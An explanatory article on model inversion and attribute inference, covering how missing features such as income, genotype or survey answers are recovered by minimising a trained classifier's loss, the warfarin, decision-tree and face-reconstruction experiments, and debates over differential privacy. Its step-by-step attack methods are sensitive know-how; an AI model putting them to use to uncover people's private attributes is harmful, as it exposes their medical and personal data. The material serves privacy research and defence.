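# Recovering missing input features by minimising a trained classifier's loss, and what this reveals about training data

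## How a gap in a record is filled by lowering a classifier's loss

Recovering missing input features by loss minimisation means using a trained classifier to guess the unknown parts of a record. A classifier takes a list of numbers describing something, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns a probability for each of several labels, such as "repaid" and "defaulted". Someone who has the classifier, part of a record and that record's label can try values for the missing part and keep those that give the correct label a high probability.

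This technique comes from privacy research. Hospitals and lenders train classifiers on private records, then let outsiders use or even download the classifiers, and an outsider may be able to infer from a classifier what the records contain. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to April 2026, covers more than 130 papers and dates the formal study of the problem to 2014. A recovered value can be wrong, and even a correct one may not depend on the person's own record, because training also fits a classifier to general patterns, for instance that people who repay loans tend to earn more.

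Researchers name these inferences by what the outsider wants to learn. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data, and attribute inference means inferring sensitive attributes of training records. Filling a gap in a record by lowering the loss is a kind of attribute inference. Many authors also count it as model inversion, because it searches for inputs that a model maps to a given output.

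### The problem and two ways to solve it

Suppose a lender has a classifier that uses a borrower's income and years in their job to predict whether they will repay. Anna is one of the borrowers, and her neighbour has obtained the classifier. The neighbour knows how long Anna has had her job and that she repaid, but not her income. Job tenure is the known feature, income is the unknown feature, "repaid" is the label, and the lender's classifier is the target model. Anna is a member if the lender trained the classifier on her record, and a non-member otherwise.

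Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make a quantity called the loss small. A classifier's loss on one record is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that can be changed, showing how fast the loss rises or falls as that number increases slightly. Training keeps the records fixed and changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Filling a gap uses the same procedure but keeps the weights fixed and changes the missing part of the record.

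Written out, the task is to

minimise L( f(x_known, x_unknown), y ) over x_unknown

where f is the target model with its weights fixed, y is the label and L is the loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features*, use almost this notation. They fill the gap as a step towards deciding whether an incomplete record was in the training data.

If the unknown feature has only a few possible values, the neighbour can put each one into the record, run the classifier, and keep the value that gives the lowest loss. This is also the value for which the classifier gives the true label the highest probability. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) calls this procedure confidence-based attribute inference. It always finds the lowest-loss candidate, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of unknown features grows.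 Ten unknown features with ten values each have ten billion combinations, and a photograph with half its pixels missing has far too many to try.

The other way is gradient descent on the inputs, which researchers first used in 2015 to recover faces from a recognition model. In the version of Wang, Liu and colleagues, the unknown features start at zero so that arbitrary starting values do not dominate the first steps. The procedure then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the completed record, discards the part for the known features, moves the unknown features one step against the remaining gradient, and repeats. This can handle thousands of unknown features at once, but it settles in a minimum near its starting point, which may not be the lowest one. It also treats every feature as a continuous number, so a yes-or-no entry stored as 0 or 1 can end up at 0.43.

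Gradient descent in this form needs white-box access, meaning the model's weights and gradients, while trying candidates needs only black-box access, meaning the outputs. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, point out that an outsider who sees the full list of probabilities can compute the loss without help from the model's owner. The outsider can also estimate a gradient by changing one input slightly and measuring the change in loss, though this takes at least one extra query per unknown feature per step. NIST's definition of white-box access includes knowledge of the training data, which would leave nothing to infer here. NIST would call an attacker with the weights but not the data gray-box, but most papers on inversion call this white-box.

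### Why a low loss is only half of the answer

A low loss at some income means that, according to the classifier, Anna would be likely to repay if she earned that much. The neighbour instead wants to know how likely that income is, given that she repaid. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities.

p(x_unknown | x_known, y) = p(y | x_known, x_unknown) · p(x_unknown | x_known) / p(y | x_known)

The denominator does not contain the unknown features, so it has no effect on which value comes out on top. Taking minus the logarithm of what remains gives

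−log p(x_unknown | x_known, y) = loss − log p(x_unknown | x_known) + a constant

provided the classifier's probabilities are close to the true ones. The classifier supplies the first term on the right and nothing else. The second comes from the prior, which is what the neighbour assumes about likely incomes for someone with Anna's job tenure before consulting the classifier at all.

Imputation is the ordinary statistical method of filling gaps in a table from patterns in other records. Jayaraman and Evans define it as choosing the most probable value given the known features, without using the target model. Minimising the loss therefore uses only the first factor of Bayes' rule, and plain imputation uses only the second. Jayaraman and Evans also test a combination that multiplies the classifier's probability for the true label by the probability of the candidate value given the known features.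 This product is the closest an outsider can get to the right-hand side of Bayes' rule.

A neighbour has no list of the lender's customers and so has to estimate the prior from auxiliary data, meaning records from the same or a similar population. The classifier's probabilities may also be off, since neural networks are often overconfident or underconfident. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with an adjustable weight on the prior. At a weight of zero, the search ignores the prior and returns the single input that the classifier scores highest. As the weight goes to infinity, the classifier stops having any influence, and the results are draws from the auxiliary data's distribution. A weight of one gives Bayes' rule. Zhou and colleagues write the usual method for images in the same form, as a loss plus a weighted penalty on unnatural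 pictures, because the loss alone does not determine a single answer.

Anyone with enough labelled auxiliary data could estimate the left-hand side of Bayes' rule directly, without the classifier. If the classifier's probabilities matched the population exactly, it would save the neighbour that work but add no information specific to Anna. Information a trained model contains about one member's record in particular can enter this formula only as an error in the model's probability, caused by that record being in the training data.

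### A worked example

Let the lender's classifier be a logistic model, about the simplest there is:

p(repaid) = sigmoid(x1 + 2·x2), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

x1 is job tenure and x2 is income, both scaled so that the average borrower is at 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Anna's x1 is 1, and y is 1 because she repaid. The neighbour's first guess for her income is the average, x2 = 0. The model returns sigmoid(1) = 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. The slope of the loss in x2 is −2·(1 − 0.731) = −0.538, so one gradient step of size 1 raises x2 to 0.538 and lowers the loss to 0.118. Further steps keep raising x2.

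| Gradient steps | x2 (income) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 3.65 | 0.00025 |

The loss has no minimum, because in this model a higher income always makes repayment more likely. After a thousand steps, Anna's income is 3.65 standard deviations above the average, a level that fewer than one borrower in 7,000 would reach if incomes followed a bell curve. The middle column therefore mostly reflects how many steps the neighbour ran.

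Bounds keep the estimate from growing without limit, but they don't help much. If the neighbour knows that no income lies more than two standard deviations from the average, the loss is lowest at exactly 2, so the method assigns every borrower who repaid the highest income allowed. Stopping the minimisation early gives a less extreme estimate, but one that depends on the starting point and the step size.

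Adding a prior gives a better estimate. Suppose incomes among people with Anna's job tenure follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The negative logarithm of that curve is x2²/2 plus a constant, so the neighbour now minimises the loss plus x2²/2. The minimum lies where x2 = 2·(1 − sigmoid(1 + 2·x2)), which gives x2 of about 0.32. If Anna had defaulted, the estimate would have been about −0.75. The result depends heavily on the weight given to the prior. At a tenth of the proper weight, the estimate of 0.32 rises to 0.98, and at ten times the proper weight it falls to 0.05.

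Trying every candidate value has the same problem. Suppose x2 instead records whether the borrower owns a home, 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a borrower who repaid, the loss is 0.313 at 0 and 0.049 at 1, so the search returns "homeowner". But if only one in twenty people with Anna's job tenure owns a home, Bayes' rule compares 0.731 × 0.95 = 0.695 for "no home" with 0.953 × 0.05 = 0.048 for "homeowner", so "no home" is far more likely. The search would agree with Bayes' rule only if about 43% or more of such people were homeowners.

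The runaway income has a counterpart in deep networks. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Far enough from the origin in any given direction, such a network is a linear function, and they proved, under a very mild condition, that scaling up almost any input drives the probability of some class to 1. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values are bounded. But bounded values are not enough to make the method work on photographs. Wang, Fu and colleagues note that, on deep image classifiers, gradient steps on the pixels tend to produce changes that are unnatural or too small to see, and that raise the probability of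 the label without drawing anything recognisable.

### Plausible values, accurate values, and whose information it is

With the prior in place, 0.32 is a sensible guess at Anna's income, but it is also the guess for everyone else with her job tenure who repaid. The label narrows the possible incomes a little, reducing their standard deviation from 1 to roughly 0.8. If Anna really earns 1.2 standard deviations less than average, the guess is still plausible, since plenty of real borrowers have incomes near 0.32, but it is far from her true income.

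Statisticians distinguish between guessing missing values accurately and filling them in realistically. The textbook section *Imputation is not prediction* compares methods by simulation. Regression imputation, which fills each gap with the value on a fitted line, is better at recreating the missing numbers, but it leads to biased estimates and confidence intervals that are too short. In the loan example, giving every tenured, repaying borrower an income of exactly 0.32 likewise produces good individual guesses but an unrealistic column of incomes. Random draws from the bell curve would look more realistic but be less accurate. So looking realistic is only weak evidence that a reconstruction is correct, and a reconstruction with a low average error may still be unrealistic.

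Accuracy alone also can't show whether the lender's classifier has leaked Anna's record. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, gives the example of someone who predicts a person's sex from a table of professions with 98% accuracy. If the people are construction workers and the guess is always "male", it is right 98% of the time because 98% of construction workers are men. No record has leaked, since the guess would be just as good for a worker who was never in the table.

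*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), written about the 2020 US census, describes the distinction in causal terms, separating the effect of using one person's data from what the data reveal about a group. Differential privacy limits the first by guaranteeing that replacing one person's record changes what training produces only slightly. A number called epsilon sets the limit on that change, and smaller values give stronger protection. A lender who trained with a small epsilon could tell Anna that the neighbour's guess would have been much the same without her record, but could not promise her that the guess would be wrong.

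Population patterns may still be harmful. Jayaraman and Evans argue that when outsiders know little about a population beforehand, a model that reveals its patterns can help them guess more accurately about individuals, including people whose records were not in the training data. They think this should count as a privacy risk. It is a different risk because Anna cannot avoid it by keeping her record out of the training data.

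### The hypothesis of low-loss regions around training records

The filled-in value tells us about Anna in particular only if training on her record changed the loss near her true income. Overfitting might cause such a change. Training directly lowers the loss only on the training records. The loss on new records from the same population usually falls too, because general patterns carry over, but it tends to stay higher. A flexible model may overfit, meaning that it fits the training records better than the new ones. This could leave a dip in the loss surface around each record that the model has memorised. Wang, Liu and colleagues call these dips loss valleys and build their method on them. If the known features put the search near the right valley, gradient descent might reach the missing values.

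A large network can have such a valley, but a logistic model with two weights cannot, since its loss slopes one way throughout. Take the Anna who earns 1.2 standard deviations below average and repaid anyway. The general pattern gives her repayment a probability of only 0.20 and a loss of 1.62, and a network with enough spare capacity can cut that loss by raising the predicted probability of repayment near her record. A borrower who fits the pattern already has a low loss, so hardly any valley would need to form. This fits with an observation in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that outliers affect the trained model far more than typical records do. If the mechanism works, it should therefore work best for unusual people.

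Even then, the search may not reach Anna's valley at x2 = −1.2. If a neighbour starts at x2 = 0, the slope leads the search towards higher incomes, away from the valley. Scanning every possible income would cover the valley, but it would also find a lower loss at much higher incomes, and the neighbour couldn't tell from the losses that the valley was the place to stop. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not expect to recover the exact record, because several training records can share the same known features, and the result is then a blend of them.

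The most direct evidence for valleys comes from a test called Merlin in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020). The test adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.01) to a complete record a hundred times and counts how often the loss goes up. Near the bottom of a valley it should go up nearly every time, while for a non-member it should go either way. The paper then combines Merlin with limits on the loss itself and tunes the thresholds to maximise precision. When the pool held equal numbers of members and non-members, between 95.7% and 100% of the records this combined test picked out were members, on four data sets. The models were heavily overfitted, and one was right on all its training records but on only 53% of new ones. Merlin also starts from the true record and tests only its immediate surroundings. Someone filling a gap does not have the true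 record and starts somewhere else, so the valley would need to be wide for the method to work.

*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) reports that with prolonged overfitting, the loss surface flattens around training records but keeps getting more curved around validation records, which the model did not train on. This difference helps anyone with access to the model's weights test whether a record was in the training data. The flattening makes filling gaps harder, though, because the gradient is close to zero in a flat region, so a search that reached the right region could stop anywhere in it.

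A low loss does not by itself show that a record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* shows that some records have a low loss even when the model was trained without them, and that a simple loss threshold can confidently identify only non-members, by their high loss. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) takes members and non-members whose losses are equally small after training and tells them apart by how their losses changed during training. Merlin's inventors added a lower limit on the loss because an extremely low loss usually means the record is near the global minimum, which has less to do with membership. Gradient descent on the missing features moves a record toward such points.

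Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for caution in *No Prior, No Leakage*, which examines a method for reconstructing whole training records from the weights of a two-class network. The method minimises an objective that the true training set satisfies. They proved that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many other sets satisfy it too. One way to make such a set is to split a training point into two points on either side of it, and if the data do not fill all the available dimensions, these false points can lie arbitrarily far away. When they trained a network on 500 synthetic points and ran the reconstruction from different starting distances, the final objective values were all between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse the further the starting points were from the scale of the real data. Filling one gap in a record is easier because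 the known features constrain the search, but two completed records with the same loss can still differ a great deal.

The newest work on curvature concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. According to *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), the point in training when the curvature at validation images diverges from the curvature at training images marks the start of memorisation. However, the curvature at a single image does not show how often the model reproduces that image. To judge single images, the researchers instead measured how much the loss on an image changes when they leave that image out of training.

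To settle Anna's case with the same comparison, one would train the classifier once with her record and once without it, fill in her income from each, and see whether the first guess is closer to the truth. Francis describes the general form of this check, which other researchers had developed earlier. The same inference is run on data with and without one person, this is repeated over many people, and only the improvement from including a person's data counts as a loss of privacy. An outsider cannot do this exactly, because it requires the rest of the training data, but can train a shadow model on auxiliary data to stand in for the version without Anna.

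## The first experiments: drug doses, survey answers and faces

The first model inversion experiment was about doses of warfarin, a medicine that stops blood from clotting. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Some of the difference is genetic, so medical researchers fit models that predict the dose from age, height, weight, other medicines and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. They often publish the model while keeping the patients' records private. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether someone could use such a model in reverse, to infer a patient's gene variants from the dose.

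### From a dose to a genotype

The records came from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which had collected them at 21 sites in nine countries. They were public and contained no names, so they could stand in for the private data used to train other dosing models. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted the target model, a linear regression, to 2,644 patients and set 853 others aside. A linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual dose.

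The person making the inference has the model and the patient's stable dose, meaning the dose that doctors settled on after weeks of adjustment. They also have two things that studies commonly publish: how common each value of each feature is, and how large the model's errors usually are. About the patient they know either age, race, height and weight, or everything except the genes. The guess takes four steps:

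1. Write out every completed record that agrees with what they know about the patient.
2. Run the model on each one to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each completed record a weight, which is the probability of an error as large as the gap between its predicted dose and the real one, multiplied by how common each of its feature values is.
4. Add up the weights of all the records that share a genotype, and choose the genotype with the largest total.

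If the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, minus the logarithm of the weight in step 3 is

(y − f(x))² / (2σ²) − Σ log p_i(x_i) + a constant

where y is the real dose, f(x) the predicted one and p_i(x_i) the frequency of each feature value. The first term is the regression's own loss, scaled by the size of its errors, and the second is a prior. This is the same sum as in Anna's case, but with a cruder prior. Multiplying the frequencies treats the features as independent, so the method ignores any link between, say, race and genotype. Fredrikson and colleagues defended this as the least biased assumption for someone who knows only the separate frequencies, and conceded that in some populations it would guess badly.

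VKORC1 has three genotypes, G/G, A/G and A/A. As an invented example, suppose they have frequencies of 36%, 34% and 30%, and that for a patient of a certain age and build the model predicts 6 mg a day with G/G, 4.5 mg with A/G and 3 mg with A/A. Suppose also that the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 mg, and that the patient takes 3.5 mg a day. The scaled weights then give probabilities of 14% for G/G, 42% for A/G and 44% for A/A. So the method returns A/A, with a 56% chance of being wrong.

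The real results were similar in size. Always predicting the most common VKORC1 genotype is right for 36% of patients, while the inversion was right for up to 58%. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a model on the same data specifically to predict the genotype, and it was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the inversion. The inversion had a higher AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a random patient with one genotype above a random patient with another, averaged over the pairs of genotypes. Random guessing scores 0.5. For CYP2C9, the most common combination covers 75% of patients, and neither the inversion nor the purpose-built model did better than always predicting it.

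The VKORC1 guesses were 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for the 853 others (the paper's introduction gives 4). They were still more accurate on average for patients in the training data when the researchers split the data afresh 100 times. So a small part of the 22-point gain came from a patient's record being in the training data, but most of it applied to anyone whose dose and demographics the guesser knew.

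### What private dosing would cost patients

Fredrikson and colleagues then tried to stop the inference with two existing differential privacy algorithms. The functional mechanism adds random noise to the formula that the regression minimises. The other algorithm releases a noisy synthetic copy of the table, and anyone can fit a regression to it. With the functional mechanism and an epsilon of 1 or less, the VKORC1 guesses were no better for patients in the training data than for other patients, and only about 5 points better than always guessing the most common genotype. The gap between the two groups had returned at an epsilon of 5, and by 20 the private models revealed nearly as much as the ordinary one.

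The noise that hides patients' genes also distorts the doses the model recommends. To see how this would affect patients, the researchers simulated a clinical trial based on the design of a real one, CoumaGen. They drew simulated patients from the 853 and tested three starting doses on each: a fixed 10 mg a day, a dose from the ordinary genetic model, and a dose from a private model. The model set the dose for the first two days and influenced it for the rest of the first week. After that, the simulation adjusted the dose at clinic visits until day 90, using standard rules based on how slowly the patient's blood clotted. The researchers used a pharmacological model to predict how each patient's blood would respond, and published statistics to convert the responses into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

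At an epsilon of 5 or below, dosing with private models was generally more dangerous than the fixed dose, which uses no personal data. The risk of death was up to 1.26 times as high. Private models did better than the fixed dose only at an epsilon of 20 or more, where they gave very little privacy.

This result reached a wide audience in June 2016, when the cryptographer Matthew Green described it in a blog post, *What is Differential Privacy?*, the day after Apple announced that it would use the technique. Green wrote that the noisy model "had a tendency to kill" its simulated patients, and presented this as an extreme example of the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. The example was already out of date. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) had repeated the experiment on the same data with a simpler algorithm, which fits a regression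 with a penalty on large weights and then adds noise to the finished weights. At an epsilon of 0.1, their model was nearly as accurate as one without any privacy protection, and its simulated patients faced a much smaller risk than under the functional mechanism, so the danger in the first simulation came largely from the algorithms of 2014.

But the more accurate models were also easier to invert. At an epsilon of 0.2, an idealised version of the new algorithm had a mean squared error of 1.82, against 22.57 for the functional mechanism, and inversion guessed VKORC1 correctly for 45% of patients, against 35%. Always guessing the most common genotype would score about 35%. These patients were outside the training data, so the result did not breach the privacy guarantee, which limits only what a model reveals about the records it was trained on. Inversion worked better because the model had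 learned the relation between genes and doses more accurately. Wu and colleagues also proved that, quite generally, less noise makes a model both more accurate and easier to invert.

### Survey answers in decision trees

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) applied the warfarin estimator to decision trees. A decision tree tests one feature of a record at a time until the record reaches an end point, then predicts the most common label among the training records that ended there. BigML, a company that hosted models for its customers, had a public gallery of decision trees. Two of them were trained on surveys that each included an embarrassing question, and the answer to that question was the unknown feature. In one survey, the news site FiveThirtyEight had asked Americans how they like their steak and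 whether they had ever cheated on a partner, and 332 people had answered both questions. The other was the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, from which the researchers used 16,127 people who had answered questions about how happy their marriage was and whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year.

With black-box access, the method was the same as for warfarin, except that it used a table of how often the tree predicted one label when another was correct, instead of the size of the regression's errors. Anyone could download some of the trees in full, including the number of training records that had followed each path. The white-box method found the paths that fit the known features and used those counts to estimate how likely each candidate answer was.

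The results below cover the published trees, which BigML's users had trained on everyone in the data. Positive predictive value is the share of "yes" guesses that were correct, and recall is the share of true "yes" answers that the method found.

| Survey | Method | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | Always guess "no" | 82.9% | – | 0% |
| Steak | Black-box | 85.8% | 85.7% | 21.1% |
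| Steak | White-box | 86.4% | 100% | 21.1% |
| General Social Survey | Always guess "no" | 82.0% | – | 0% |
| General Social Survey | Black-box | 80.0% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| General Social Survey | White-box | 80.3% | 100% | 0.7% |

The 100% figures are less alarming than they look because they are based on few people. In the steak survey, the percentages imply that 57 people admitted cheating. The white-box method identified 12 of them and nobody else, while the black-box method identified 12 correctly and 2 wrongly. In the General Social Survey, a recall of 0.7% is about twenty people. The accuracy figures for that survey are also inconsistent, since a method that never wrongly guesses "yes" cannot be less accurate than one that always guesses "no".

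The stronger evidence is the difference between people in the training data (members) and people outside it. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart trained 100 new trees on random halves of the data and compared the guesses for the two groups. Positive predictive value was as much as 70 points higher for members, and recall as much as 20 points higher. The warfarin gap had been 3 points. The trees' greater capacity probably explains the difference. The warfarin regression has about fourteen weights fitted to 2,644 patients, whereas a tree can keep splitting until a path holds only a handful of respondents, and the count on that path nearly describes them individually. The leak was also easy to reduce in this case. When the researchers made the tree split on infidelity first, its predictions were at their most accurate and the inversion did only 1% better than guessing.

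### Faces from a name

The third experiment in the 2015 paper used black-and-white portraits with 10,304 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. For each portrait, the guesser knew none of the pixel values, only the label, which was a person's name. The target models were face recognisers trained on a small collection from AT&T's laboratory in Cambridge, with ten photographs each of 40 people. Seven photographs of each person were used for training, and three were held out.

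Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart replaced the search over candidates with gradient descent on the pixels, which minimised

c(x) = 1 − f_name(x) + AuxTerm(x)

Here f_name(x) is the probability that the network gives to the person's name for the image x, and AuxTerm represents anything else the guesser knows about the picture. AuxTerm was zero when the guesser had only the name. In a companion experiment, the guesser had a blurred photograph of an unidentified face and tried to sharpen it enough to name the person.

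Without the extra term, this cost falls whenever the usual loss falls, so both are lowest at the same point. But at a probability p, the usual loss is 1/p times as steep. A network that chooses between 40 people gives each of them a probability of around 1/40 for an uninformative image, so the first steps from such an image are about forty times smaller than with the usual loss.

The search starts with every pixel at zero and moves the image against the gradient, with a step size of 0.1. It stops after 5,000 steps, after 100 steps without improvement, or when the cost passes a threshold. The paper sets this threshold at 0.99, which makes sense as a probability for the right name, but the pseudocode compares it with the cost, which would end the search almost immediately.

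They ran it on three networks. Softmax regression extends the logistic model in Anna's example to many classes. The multilayer perceptron has one layer of units between the pixels and the output. The stacked denoising autoencoder has two, which learn to compress images so that the images can be rebuilt.

| Network | Units in hidden layers | Error on new photographs | Average steps | Average time per face |
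|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | none | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,000 | 4.2% | 3,096 | 22 minutes |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | 1,000 and 300 | 3.3% | 4,729 | 12 minutes |

The autoencoder's raw reconstructions were very noisy, so for this network the researchers cleaned up the image during the search. They searched over compressed versions of the image. After each step they decoded the result into pixels, applied one filter to remove noise and another to sharpen edges, and compressed it again. Later researchers extended this idea by searching only among realistic images.

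Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to test whether the faces were recognisable. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five real portraits, and picked the matching person or answered that none matched. The right person was among the five in 80% of the trials, always in a photograph that the network had not trained on. For softmax regression, 75% of all answers were correct, and when the person was present, workers found them up to 87% of the time. Results for the two deeper networks were clearly worse, though still at least double the rate for random guessing. The paper also reports close to 95% for "skilled" workers on softmax regression, but it counts only people who completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% right, so the figure leaves out everyone who did badly. All of these figures measure whether a picture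 is good enough to pick someone out of a small line-up, and a blurry likeness can pass that test without matching any photograph.

Black-box access was enough to reconstruct faces from the softmax regression model. Estimating the gradient from queries took about a minute per face and gave images that looked the same as those from white-box access. For the deeper networks, it would have taken 50 to 80 days per face. Rounding the reported probabilities to the nearest 0.05 made the black-box reconstructions unrecognisable.

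### Why faces worked and most classes would not

The success with softmax regression has a simple mathematical explanation. That network has no hidden layers, so its score for person k is a weighted sum of the pixels, with a list of weights w_k. The gradient of the person's probability with respect to the image is

p_k · (w_k − Σ_j p_j w_j)

where p_j is the probability given to person j. Each step therefore paints the weights for person k onto the image, minus an average of everybody's weights. Those weights are themselves made of photographs. A training step on a picture of person k adds a little of that picture to w_k, and a step on a picture of someone else subtracts a little of it. What comes out of the search is close to a blend of seven photographs of one person, with traces of the other 39 people removed.

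*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced the membership test for trained classifiers, explains that inversion from a label produces an average of the features that characterise a class. In a face recogniser each class is one person, so the average still looks like that person. The paper also reports the results of inverting a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. None of the ten resulting images showed a recognisable object, and the best, the truck, faintly resembled an average of all the trucks. The same method would yield an average of many patients' genomes from the warfarin model, and a typical borrower who repaid from the model used by Anna's lender.

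*An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) notes one exception, an extreme kind of overfitting in which the training sample contains the whole class. The face recogniser comes close, because it has no output for anybody who was not in its training data. Model depth was a second limit. *The Secret Revealer* reports that earlier inversion attacks had succeeded only on simple models such as linear and logistic regression, and that attempts on neural networks, even simple ones, had not produced convincing results.

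The two founding papers thus used "model inversion" for rather different activities. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) separates them and reserves "model inversion attribute inference" for cases like the warfarin experiment, where the attacker knows a person's other attributes.

### Is a correct guess about a stranger a privacy breach?

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* objects that inferring VKORC1 from a warfarin dose exposes nobody's record, just as guessing that a construction worker is male does not, because the relation between gene and dose also holds for patients outside the study. This objection does not apply to the faces. In support, the paper refers readers to "Statistical inference considered harmful", a June 2016 blog post by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. The paper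 concedes that the genes of patients in the training data were 4% easier to guess, but adds that the guesser could not see this advantage without already knowing who those patients were.

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues put the objection more sharply in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), part of a dispute about the US census. Anyone who learns that a man smokes, they point out, can infer from studies done before he was born that he has a raised risk of cancer. To call that inference a breach would be to "define science to be a privacy attack". The warfarin case adds a practical difficulty. A dosing model is useful because it captures how genes affect the dose, so a defence that blocked the guess for everyone would have to hide that relationship, which doctors need.

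The reply is that knowing where the guess came from does not help the patient. Wu and colleagues accept that someone who cares only about differential privacy can ignore inversion, but they report anecdotal evidence that some medical professionals worry about it, and they call its meaning for privacy an open question. Han and Wang argue in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that accurate reasoning from other people's records can disclose a person's private information, even though differential privacy by assumption does not count this as a violation. Genetic data is a clear example because relatives share genes. In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, Simon Lin, a co-author of the warfarin study, asked whether he would need the consent of his siblings or his unborn children before publishing his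 own genetic data.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the decision is specified. The 3-point gap matters to a patient deciding whether to join the study, since the rest of the guess would work without them. A hospital deciding whether to publish the model should consider the full 22 points, but only to the extent that outsiders could not get the same pattern elsewhere. For warfarin they could, because more than fifty papers on predicting the dose from these genes had appeared by early 2013. The guesser must also already know the patient's stable dose, which is itself medical information. The reply is stronger for a model that captures an unpublished pattern. Differential privacy does not help in that case, and the warfarin study suggested that where privacy and usefulness fundamentally conflict, restricting who gets the model may be the best answer.

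Legal scholarship also considered the gap between members of the training set and other people. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), a paper on how data protection law applies to trained models, describes model inversion as recovering data about members, and expects these data to be more accurate than characteristics inferred about others. Neither founding paper had used that gap as its main measure of success. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) did, with a score for attribute inference that is zero when the guess works equally well on the training data and on the general population.

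## Guessing an attribute from the size of the model's error

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Samuel Yeom, Irene Giacomelli, Matt Fredrikson and Somesh Jha formally defined a measure of the gap between members and other people, which was 3 points in the warfarin study. They also generalised the method of that study, which Fredrikson and Jha had worked on, into a rule for guessing one missing attribute, and worked out how attribute inference relates to membership inference.

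### Membership advantage and attribute advantage

Both measures come from a game. An experimenter draws records from a population, trains a model on them and tosses a coin. On heads, the experimenter takes a random record from the training data, and on tails a fresh one from the population. A guesser who sees this record and the model, and who also knows the population's statistics, has to say how the coin fell. The membership advantage is

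P(guesser says "member" | member) − P(guesser says "member" | non-member)

A guesser who ignores the model scores 0, because the record alone is equally likely after heads and after tails. In the second game, the guesser sees the record with one attribute hidden and has to name its value. The attribute advantage is

P(right value | member) − P(right value | non-member)

Patterns that hold across the population improve guesses about both groups, so their effect cancels out. On this measure, the warfarin result is 0.03, and guessing that a construction worker is male scores 0.

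Yeom and colleagues considered another definition of attribute advantage, which subtracts the success of the best possible guess without the model. They rejected it because a model that had learned only a general trend would score well on it. Under the definition they chose, a guesser can raise the score by deliberately answering wrongly for people who look like non-members. They accept this, since anyone who can do it has already found out something about who the members are. But it means a positive attribute advantage does not guarantee that anyone's attribute became easier to guess.

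### Weighing each candidate value by its error

As in the warfarin study, the guesser puts each possible value t of the hidden attribute into the record and runs the model. The guess is the value with the highest score:

score(t) = P(t) · f(y − prediction with t)

Here P(t) is how common t is in the population, y is the true outcome, and f is the same kind of bell curve as before, whose standard deviation is the model's typical error on its training data.

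Suppose Anna's lender also has a regression model that predicts how many months a borrower will take to repay. Anna took 32 months, and her neighbour wants to know whether she owns a home. With the rest of her record filled in, the model predicts 30 months if she owns a home and 36 if she doesn't, so the errors are +2 and −4 months. Say 30% of borrowers own a home. The table gives the score for two versions of the model, with typical training errors of 4 months and 2 months. The first factor in each product is the height of the bell curve at that error, relative to its peak.

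| Candidate | Error | Score, typical error 4 months | Score, typical error 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | +2 | 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.26 | 0.61 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| No home | −4 | 0.61 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.14 × 0.7 = 0.09 |

With the looser model, the neighbour guesses "no home", even though "owns a home" gives the smaller error. An error of 4 months is common for this model, so the neighbour's guess follows the frequencies. With the tighter model, an error of 4 months is rare enough to outweigh the frequencies, and the guess changes to "owns a home".

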